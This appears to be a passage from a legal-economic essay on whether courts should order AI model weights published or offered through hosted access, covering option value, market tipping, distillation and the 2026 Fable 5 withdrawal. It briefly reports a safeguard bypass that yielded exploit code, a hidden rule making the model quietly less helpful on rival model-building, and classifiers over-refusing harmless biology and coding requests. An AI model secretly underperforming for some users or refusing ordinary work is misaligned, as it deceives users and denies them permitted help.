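Pfizer held the patent on tetracycline and shared the market with American Cyanamid under a licensing agreement. The patent examiner suspected that an older process for making another antibiotic, aureomycin, already produced some tetracycline. If so, tetracycline wasn't new and he would have rejected the application. Pfizer's own scientists had used the older process to make a broth in which about 5% of the antibiotic activity was tetracycline. Pfizer didn't tell him this and instead submitted tests of a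 much weaker broth, and he granted the patent. Cyanamid also knew that its aureomycin contained tetracycline and didn't correct its earlier denial until months afterwards.

In 1967 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Cyanamid and Pfizer to license their patents for royalties of up to 2.5% of sales. Cyanamid also had to provide licensees, at cost, with the know-how for making aureomycin that it had given Pfizer and with live cultures of *Streptomyces aureofaciens*, the microbe that produces the drug. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the order in 1968.

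A live culture is much like a file of weights, because the recipient can use it immediately and make as many copies as it likes, and the original owner can't see how many there are. The know-how terms did not require a licensee to return the cultures if it lost its patent licence, for example by failing to pay. But the cultures went only to licensees that asked for them, and Cyanamid could require those licensees to keep the material confidential. The order is therefore a good precedent for giving weights to named firms, but none of these orders seems to have let anonymous recipients copy a company's secrets.

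### When compulsory openness raises fees

Some economists think that forcing a developer to open its model could leave customers worse off. In the model that Xu and colleagues built, revised in November 2026, an incumbent developer sells access to a deployer, which is a company that adapts the AI for its own users. In the second period, a rival developer offers the deployer an alternative of similar quality. The incumbent first chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η, which covers documentation, tools, weights and licence terms. The deployer's cost of adapting the AI in the first period is:

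C = cQ² / (1 + η)

Q is the quality the deployer achieves, which also determines how much people use the product, and c sets the general level of costs. More openness makes adaptation cheaper. It also helps the deployer switch later, because some of what the incumbent discloses is useful for adapting the rival's AI. Experience pulls the other way, since a deployer that has used the incumbent's AI a lot finds it cheaper to continue. If both developers charge the same in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent when:

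kQ ≥ η

Here k measures how strongly experience reduces later costs. Both the incumbent's best strategy and the effect of requiring full openness depend on k.

| Effect of experience (k) | Incumbent's choice | Deployer's second-period supplier | Effect of requiring full openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High fee, full openness | Rival | None |
| Medium | High fee, restricted openness | Incumbent | Raises welfare |
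| Strong | Low fee, greater but still partial openness | Incumbent | Can raise or lower welfare |

When experience matters a lot, the incumbent charges a low fee to get the deployer used to its AI, and earns the money back later. But full openness makes the rival so attractive that the deployer will leave anyway, so the incumbent has no reason to keep the fee low and charges as much as it can in the first period.

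The paper's illustrative values include fees of 0.5 and 2.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. With k at 0.26, its formulas imply that the incumbent chooses the low fee and an openness of about 1.41. Requiring full openness raises openness only slightly, to 1.5, but raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. In the first period, Q falls from 5.4 to 3.1, and welfare (the companies' profits plus the benefit to users) falls by about 13 units. In the second period, the deployer gains from an alternative that is cheaper to adapt, but this adds only about 8 units of welfare. Xu and colleagues call a net loss of this kind an openness trap.

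The trap is narrow in this example. Requiring full openness lowers welfare only if k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the very top of the range studied. Below that, it helps or makes no difference. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with other developers' AI. If the rival has to pay to enter the market, requiring openness can raise welfare by making entry worthwhile.

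A more basic problem with applying the result to published weights is that the model lets the incumbent set the price of using its AI even after opening it. That is realistic if the incumbent must publish only documentation and tools. If a court made it publish the weights under a free licence, any hosting company could offer the same AI, and the incumbent would lose customers if it multiplied its fee by five. The openness trap is therefore a better argument against requiring only documentation and tools than against requiring publication of the weights. The analysis also doesn't measure the value of permanence. Xu and colleagues assume that the incumbent can't reduce its openness later, but in their main case it never wants to.

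### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese developers accused of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). On July 24 a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter defending open weights (Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend despite selling mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By early August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

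Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter, argues that open weights create competition among model developers and also in chips, applications and services. It adds that customers want to avoid being locked into one provider and losing what they have built, which is close to the argument that rivals need secure access. The letter admits that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that openness may still make AI safer because more people can find and fix weaknesses. It asks the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models.

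In a July 27 reply posted for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals.

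Amodei objected on safety grounds. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. He wanted governments to require safety tests before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released.

Each side can accuse the other of self-interest. The Next Web quoted a critic who thought Anthropic was reluctant to sign because open weights compete with its business strategy. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that the signatories have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to everyone and Meta and Mistral build open models. These motives are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but Amodei's concessions on competition are more persuasive because they go against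 his company's interests.

The letter and the reply agree that open weights can help competition and that nobody can recall them once released. They disagree mostly about which models are too dangerous to release, and a court would have to settle that question for a particular model before ordering its publication. Neither proposes forcing anyone to publish weights. Google and OpenAI signed the letter while keeping their best models closed, and would presumably fight an order to release them.

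## Weighing a release that cannot be undone

A court asked to order publication of a model's weights would have to decide before anyone knew how dangerous the model was or how fast its owner was pulling ahead of rivals. It could order hosted access first and publication later, but it couldn't undo publication. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and wild land worked out how to value keeping such a choice open.

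### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when the future costs and benefits are uncertain. Development is permanent, but untouched land can still be developed later. If people will know more by then, leaving the land alone has an extra benefit that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value.

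Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion from a plan to run a ring road through public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. Even a risk-neutral court can therefore have good reason to wait.

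According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance for the decision-maker to learn more.

### A worked example

Suppose a court is choosing a remedy for a two-year period. The numbers in this example are invented. Publishing the weights would yield 10 units of benefit a year from stronger competition. Hosted access would yield 7, because rivals invest less when they depend on the owner. With probability p, the model proves dangerous, and published weights would then cause 60 units of harm in the second year. Hosted access avoids this harm because the court will know by the end of the first year whether the model is dangerous, and the owner can then shut the service down.

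| Choice | Expected value | Value at p = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 − 60p | 15.2 |
| Host for both years | 14 | 14 |
| Host for a year, then publish only if safe | 17 − 3p | 16.76 |

Hosting the model first yields 7 in the first year. In the second year it yields 10 if the model is safe and 7 if it isn't. The expected total is 17 − 3p, where p is the probability that the model is unsafe.

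The chance to learn raises the value of starting with hosted access from 14 to 16.76, which is more than the 15.2 from immediate publication. This increase of 2.76 is the quasi-option value. A court that left it out and compared only immediate publication with two years of hosting would publish, because 15.2 is more than 14. The chance to learn also lowers the value of p below which the court should publish immediately, from 10% to about 5.3%.

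Without the information, the court would publish and expect 15.2. Learning raises that by only 1.56, which is the most the court should be willing to pay for the information. If the tests cost 2 units, the court would do better to skip them and publish. The quasi-option value does not measure this willingness to pay, as *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed in general terms.

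### When waiting is worth nothing

If the court learns nothing during the year, hosting first and then publishing is worth only 12.2, and the quasi-option value is zero. It is also zero if nothing the court could learn would change its decision.

Suppose an imperfect test catches a share d of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. Waiting for the result and publishing if the model passes is worth 12.2 + 4.56d. This beats publishing at once only if the test catches more than about 66% of dangerous models. If it catches fewer than about 39%, a pass leaves so much doubt that the court should keep the model hosted whatever the result, so the test has no value.

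Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not it went ahead. That is only partly true of AI models. A year of hosted access shows what customers ask for, but not what strangers would do with an unfiltered copy. Some of that evidence comes only from releasing a model, though not necessarily the same one. If another developer releases a comparable model in the meantime, the court can watch what people do with it.

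The Google search case shows how much a court can learn in a year. Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling that Google was a monopolist mentioned ChatGPT only twice. In his remedies opinion a year later, he wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). He found the AI market highly competitive, which seems to have weighed against harsher remedies. He also said he was ready to reconsider a ban on Google's payments if his milder remedies failed. If he had ordered an irreversible remedy in 2024, he could not have changed it in response to what he learned later.

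### Estimating the danger

The 8% is the hardest number in the example to justify. A court could begin by testing the model with its safeguards removed. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss when it retrained the models for harmful purposes and reported that they still did not reach its threshold for high capability.

Models that are already public give some sense of what to expect. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model stalled at around step 11, at an estimated $46 a run. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. According to the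 summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by October 2026 a newer version, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

These tests measure what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who uses it and how well others can defend themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, include both factors in their method for estimating risk. They recommend stricter danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer can't add controls after releasing the weights. Zhipu, which co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, gives away the weights of its GLM models, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

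An 8% chance of losing 60 units is an expected loss of 4.8. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing 4,800 has the same expected loss, but a year of hosted access would probably not reveal a danger that rare. The court would then have to choose between publishing now, worth 15.2, and never publishing, worth 14. At the same odds, never publishing would be better if the possible loss were above 6,000. Waiting is therefore more useful for dangers that testing or experience can expose fairly soon, such as hacking, than for a rare catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, because a year without incident is little evidence that the catastrophe won't happen.

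### If the market tips while the court waits

So far, waiting has cost only the 3 units of benefit that hosted access fails to deliver in the first year. But a dominant firm could use that year to sign up customers and phone makers until the market tips, meaning that it shifts to one firm that later entrants can hardly dislodge. Let q be the probability that this happens despite hosted access and destroys all the benefit in the second year. Hosting first is then worth:

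7 + (1 − q)(10 − 3p)

At p = 0.08, publishing now is better if q is above about 0.16. A market with a 16% risk of tipping each year has about an even chance of tipping within four years.

| Chance that the model is dangerous (p) | Publish now | Wait, with no tipping risk | Tipping risk (q) above which publishing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 17.6 | 16.88 | Publishing always wins |
| 0.06 | 16.4 | 16.82 | 0.04 |
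| 0.08 | 15.2 | 16.76 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 14.0 | 16.70 | 0.28 |
| 0.12 | 12.8 | 16.64 | 0.40 |

For each percentage point added to the probability of danger, the probability that the market will tip must be about six points higher to justify publishing the weights. Nobody can estimate either probability that precisely, so a court should be suspicious of an expert who claims to settle the question by calculation.

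For the models themselves, q looks fairly low. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of them offered the best performance available at some price, up from two about three years earlier, and firms usually held such a position for only a few months. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) also found that the leading models changed often and that no single model dominated every use.

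Economists often measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that this index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026 in the market for running language models, and concludes that antitrust intervention has become less urgent. However, the paper has no sales volumes, so it estimates market shares from proxies. It also calls the market "moderately concentrated" because it uses a cut-off of 2,500 for high concentration. The 2023 US merger guidelines use 1,800, so the market would still count as highly concentrated under them.

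A market can also become more concentrated while its leaders change rank. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Their combined share rose from 69% to 88%. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* calls the result an oligopoly. Only 11% of business teams had changed provider in the previous year, because companies tend to add a supplier and keep the old one. This helps a newcomer get its first customers, but it also makes it hard for any company to take the whole market.

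The danger of tipping seems greater in the products built on the models. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* estimates that the combined share of the three most-used consumer models rose from around 85% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at over 84% of the market for agents, which carry out tasks for users. An agent that has stored a user's history is hard to leave, and companies that own phones or browsers can build their own agents into them. The authority warned that the risks could materialise quickly, but thought it too early to say where the market was heading.

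As the Bell case suggests, published weights may not help rivals reach customers, so the court should count only the tipping that publication would prevent. If publication halved the risk of tipping instead of removing it, q would have to exceed about 0.33 to justify publishing now.

Any estimate of q will also go out of date. *Competition in Generative AI*, from the European think tank cep, argues that competitive conditions in AI can reverse several times during an investigation of three to five years. A court should probably hear new evidence about the market just before it makes an order, even after months of testimony.

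### Harm that would happen anyway

The 60 units of harm should include only what the release adds to the danger from models and other technology that people would have had anyway. Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk. Suppose a comparable open model would soon appear in any case, so that publication adds only 30 units. Publishing now is then worth 17.6 and waiting is worth 16.76, so publishing now is better even with no risk of tipping. The same is true for any added harm below 40.5 units.

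Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on December 3. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a general ability score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

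Other estimates vary with the tests and the model. The research group Epoch AI averaged the gap over the first months of 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later also assessed GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking.

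| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
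| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, all open models | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, American open models | 6 months |

A court should look at the gap between models in the specific danger it is worried about, which can differ from the gap in overall ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models overall but was well below the newest ones at hacking.

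All these figures describe past gaps, as *How far behind are open models?* discusses, but the court needs to know how long an open model will take to match the one the court might publish. The leading closed model in Raschka's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 against Kimi's 337, and nobody knows when an open model will reach 368. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble with funding, which would slow their models' progress three to nine months later.

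Even a short gap gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time, and they would lose it if the court published the leading model. A comparable release six months later might therefore reduce the harm by much less than half.

A comparable open model would reduce the benefit of publication too, because rivals could use that model instead. Suppose it halves the harm and also halves the advantage of publishing over hosting, from 3 units a year to 1.5. Publishing now is then worth 14.6 and waiting is worth 15.38, so waiting is again the better choice. Anyone who argues that a release would add little danger because similar models are coming should also explain why it would still add much competition.

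One fairly good answer is that an American release would help competition more than crime if Congress stopped American companies from using Chinese models. Law-abiding rivals would then have to wait for an American open model, while criminals could use the best open model from any country. On Raschka's figures, the rivals would be six months behind and the criminals would be three months behind.

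A court is most likely to consider publication when one firm is far ahead of everyone, including the open developers. The short time others take to catch up today would then be a poor guide, and the court should count most of the 60 units. If the firm isn't far ahead, others could easily match its model before the trial and appeals end. Publishing the model would then be fairly safe, but it wouldn't do much for competition.

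Judging releases by their marginal risk has a further weakness if many developers do it. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable. It is hard to improve much on this approach at present because, according to Casper and colleagues, it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

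### Two kinds of mistake

In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who became a federal judge the next year, argued that some of a court's mistakes last longer than others. If a court wrongly condemns a useful business practice, other firms have to avoid it too, and its benefits may be lost for good. The harm from wrongly permitting a bad practice fades, because high prices eventually attract competitors. He concluded that courts should worry more about condemning too much. *The Easterbrook Theorem*, which applies the argument to digital markets, stresses that he thought the lure of monopoly profits limits the damage, but didn't think markets corrected themselves perfectly.

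Easterbrook was writing about which practices to forbid, but his argument also applies to remedies, and half of it becomes stronger. A later court can overrule a bad precedent and Congress can change the law, but neither can retrieve a model from the people who downloaded it.

The other half depends on how quickly monopolies fade. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, rejects the assumptions that markets correct themselves through entry and that bad precedents outlast market power. Google is an example in his favor. Its share of search grew from nearly 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing never got above 11%, according to Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies*. Easterbrook's supporters could reply that entry did eventually come, since searches through Apple's Safari browser fell in 2025 for the first time in 22 years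 as people turned to AI. But users, advertisers and the companies that gave up can't recover what they lost in the meantime.

Lost competition can therefore be irreversible as well, which complicates the precautionary argument that a court shouldn't risk permanent harm while the evidence is uncertain. A court can't treat the mere possibility of permanent harm as decisive, because it would then have to withhold a model that might prove dangerous and also publish it without waiting, since the market might tip in the meantime.

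Supporters of each side tend to notice only the other side's excessive caution. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, Barnett (2026) criticises authorities for investigating AI markets and considering pre-emptive action before they can identify significant harm to competition. The same criticism would apply to someone who opposed every release without evidence of danger. The OECD acknowledges that acting early may hamper innovation and that acting late may leave concentration too entrenched to remedy easily. Both concerns are sensible, but a court still has to decide which risk is greater, so it has to estimate p, q and the harm, however roughly, and demand similar evidence for each.

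A court should also ask what a later court could repair. A government can still break up a firm after the market has tipped, as the American government did with AT&T. If a late break-up recovered half of the benefit lost in the second year, publishing now would be better only if q exceeded about 0.32. But Judges Mehta and Brinkema both declined to break up parts of Google after finding that it had broken the law, so a court shouldn't assume that a later one would be more willing.

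## Hosted access and what survives its withdrawal

A court could order hosted access for a year and then switch it off, but customers would keep the answers they had already received, which the worked example does not account for. A customer with enough answers can use them to train another model. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Anthropic shut them off within hours and began restoring general access nineteen days later, but its customers kept every answer they had received before the shutdown.

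### What happens to a request

A rival might run a tutoring app on the monopolist's hosted model. When a pupil asks a question, the app sends it to the host with a secret key that identifies the rival's account. The host checks the key, the account's payments and its usage limit. The host can cut the rival off most easily at this check, because it only has to cancel the key.

The host then screens the question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for potentially harmful requests and answers. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. If they block a question to its Fable 5 model, an older model answers it and the user gets a notice.

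If the question passes, the host's chips run it through the model's weights and calculate how likely each possible next word is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Classifiers may check the answer before the host sends it to the app. The host also logs the exchange for billing and to look for misuse. Anthropic required customers' data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, and admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had "real costs for us with customers".

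Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of a hosted model never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The host therefore keeps control of the model, but it cannot take back answers that an app has already saved.

### Forms of hosted access

| Form | What a rival can build | What revocation stops | What the rival keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain queries | Apps and agents that call the model | New answers | Saved answers, its own software and its tests |
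| Hosted fine-tuning | A specialised version, for example for insurance claims | All use of that version | Its training examples and saved answers |
| Internal model data | Products that flag doubtful answers; research on the model | New measurements | Saved measurements, which can help it train another model |
| Neutral host | Any of these, depending on the order | The same, if the host obeys | The same |

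With hosted fine-tuning, the version trained for a rival usually stays on the host's computers. It is often the original model plus a small add-on, which would be useless without the original even if the rival had the file. The rival therefore loses more from a cut-off than if it had only queried the model, although it could repeat the training on another company's model.

Internal model data includes the probabilities behind each word of an answer. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, the full data gives a probability for each of them, while a plain answer shows only the one picked. A medical company could use these probabilities to spot low-confidence answers, but someone trying to copy the model would also learn far more from each request. A court should probably leave this data out of an order unless rivals can show why they need it, and then limit access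 to the probabilities of the few most likely words.

A neutral host is a third party that runs the model for rivals on its own computers, so the model's owner can't read their requests or cut them off. Such a host would be hard to find. Anthropic already sells Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Google develops leading models of its own. Each extra host is also another place from which someone could steal the weights.

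### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

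In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The order applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported Lutnick's stated concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

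*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who linked the bypass to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic was right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline.

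Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls, in a statement that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported.

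The service customers got back was somewhat different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, after which they needed usage credits. If a court restored hosted access after an appeal, the model, its filters or its price might likewise have changed.

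The best-documented complaint came from Legion, an American company that makes AI tools for lawyers and employs software developers in Canada. It sued the US government on June 23. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that AI moves too fast for a company to recover lost ground. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and described the model as integral to its platform.

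Some scepticism is warranted, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only three days after releasing it, and Legion could still use the company's older models. Nineteen days is about 5% of a year, so a start-up that earns $4 million a year from a hosted model would lose about $200,000 in sales, provided its customers came back. But on June 12 nobody could tell Legion that the ban would last nineteen days. A company that expects a permanent ban might rebuild its product on another model, and that work is wasted if access returns.

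### What a rival keeps

When access ends, a product that needs the model to produce a new answer for each customer stops working, but one that the model only helped to make can carry on. For example, accounting software that a rival wrote with the monopolist's model will still run, but if the rival also uses the model to answer customers' tax questions, it will need a replacement that day.

Rivals also keep their instructions to the model, their test questions and the rest of their software. A well-prepared rival can test a second supplier's model in advance and switch to it within hours, though in a monopolised market that model's results may be much worse.

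Saved answers are harder to deal with, because a rival can use them for distillation, and the model it trains will work without the host. A rival that distilled the monopolist's model before a court ended access would keep part of the benefit that the order temporarily gave it. A court could order a known rival to delete the distilled model, but if the rival had published the weights, copies would remain.

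In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. That averages about 690 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer could easily send. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't measure how much the developers' models improved.

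Distillation would also be hard to police under an access remedy. A rival with two million daily users who each ask eight questions would send 16 million requests a day, so a limit low enough to stop a campaign like MiniMax's would severely restrict any successful rival. The host would have to examine the content of the questions, for example to see whether they covered every school subject systematically or resembled what real people ask.

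How much a distilled model improves depends on the model the developer starts with and on what the answers contain. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a favourable case, in which it trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, its 671-billion-weight reasoning model. On a hard American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-weight model trained this way scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full written reasoning. A host can return only a conclusion or a summary, which gives an imitator less to learn from but also makes the answers harder for honest rivals to check.

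The same question arises in US export law. The Commerce Department's rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, and the department might argue that a customer who can distil a model has in effect received it. That argument is doubtful, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert could, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. This may be a good reading of the rules, but it shouldn't reassure a competition court much. Distilling a model takes far less skill than reconstructing source code, and the DeepSeek result suggests that a good share of the model's ability can be transferred this way.

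Distillation also changes the value of waiting before publication. In the worked example, hosting first and then publishing only a safe model was worth 17 − 3p, where p is the probability of danger. Suppose that people distil a dangerous model during that year, and that their copies cause a share λ of the 60 units of harm that published weights would have caused. Waiting is then worth:

17 − 3p − 60pλ

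At p = 0.08, the expected value of waiting is 16.76 − 4.8λ, compared with 15.2 for publishing at once. Waiting remains the better choice as long as λ, the share of the harm that distilled copies cause, is less than about a third. That share is probably well below a third if the danger comes from rare knowledge that the filters block, and higher if it comes from general programming skill, which every customer uses.

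### Whether rivals may distil

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, according to the company's account of Fable 5's safeguards, quoted in Willison (2026). A court that ordered hosted access would have to decide how much of such a ban to keep. A total ban would preserve the court's power to reverse the order, but rivals would stay dependent on the monopolist. If the court dropped the ban, rivals could use the access to become independent, but part of the remedy would become permanent. Judge Mehta thought rivals shouldn't train language models on Google's search results.

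One compromise would let rivals train small models for a stated purpose, such as sorting customer emails, if they registered the models with the monitor and agreed to delete them if the order was reversed. A rival could still build much of its product, and the court would have a record of which models to have deleted. But somebody would have to decide when a small model had become a general one, and dishonest companies would be less likely to register their models.

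### Making the service fair

A monopolist can obey an order for hosted access and still make the service bad enough that nobody wants it. Each remedy for this has a drawback.

| Problem | Term in the order | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| High prices | The owner's own products must be able to pay the same price and break even | The monitor has to examine the owner's accounts |
| Slow answers | Rivals share a queue with the owner's products | The owner loses freedom to reserve chips for its own users |
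| Version changes | Rivals get new versions on the same day and can keep old ones for a year | Old versions occupy chips and need security fixes |
| Hidden limits | The owner must tell users when it restricts an answer | Attackers can test a visible filter until they find a gap |
| Spying on rivals' traffic | Only a separate misuse team may read it | The owner may miss patterns that other staff would recognise |
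| Sudden cut-off | Listed grounds, notice and a fast appeal | A customer that is misusing the model may keep access for longer |

Suppose the monopolist sells a chatbot for $20 a month, and the average subscriber uses the model so much that a rival would pay $25 for the same use through the API. No rival could match the chatbot's price without losing money, however efficient it was. If the chatbot costs $5 a month to run apart from the model, $15 is left to pay for the model, so the court would have to cut the API price by 40%. Tying the API price to the chatbot's price in this way works better than fixing it in dollars, because a fixed price would soon be out of date if computing costs fell. The monopolist might respond by shifting costs from the chatbot to other parts of the business, so the monitor would need to see the accounts.

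The monitor could check speed and quality by sending the same requests through a rival's account and the owner's own app at random times. A consistent difference over thousands of requests would be hard to explain as chance. The requests would have to look like ordinary traffic, or the owner could give them special treatment.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately made the model less effective at helping with requests aimed at developing leading language models, such as building the systems that train them, and did not tell users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Though small overall, that share could include most of the requests from a rival building its own model. Some developers called the practice anti-competitive, according to *Anthropic reverses course on hidden AI restrictions following developer backlash*.

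People learned of the limit from the model's system card, a document in which Anthropic described its tests and safeguards. Within days the company apologised and promised to make the limit visible. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred no such restriction. The technical explanation is plausible, but a court couldn't accept it from a monopolist, because rivals would have no way to tell a safety measure from sabotage. If some filters must stay secret, the owner could disclose them to the monitor.

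Rules that keep old versions available can conflict with security. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters in less than three weeks because of one bypass, and a rival entitled to the old service for a year would also have kept the weakness. An order could let the owner make urgent security changes immediately, provided the owner explained them to the monitor within, say, two days and applied them to its own products.

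The host can see its rivals' traffic, and this is the hardest problem to fix by rule. A rival's requests can reveal its customers, its unreleased products and the tasks it struggles with. Encryption in transit doesn't help, because the host normally has to decrypt a request to process it. Deleting the logs immediately would protect rivals but make it harder to detect distillation and crime. A separate misuse team is a reasonable compromise, though its members work for the monopolist and may later move to its product teams. A neutral host would be better if the court could find one that both sides trusted with the model.

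### Windsurf and the fear of a cut-off

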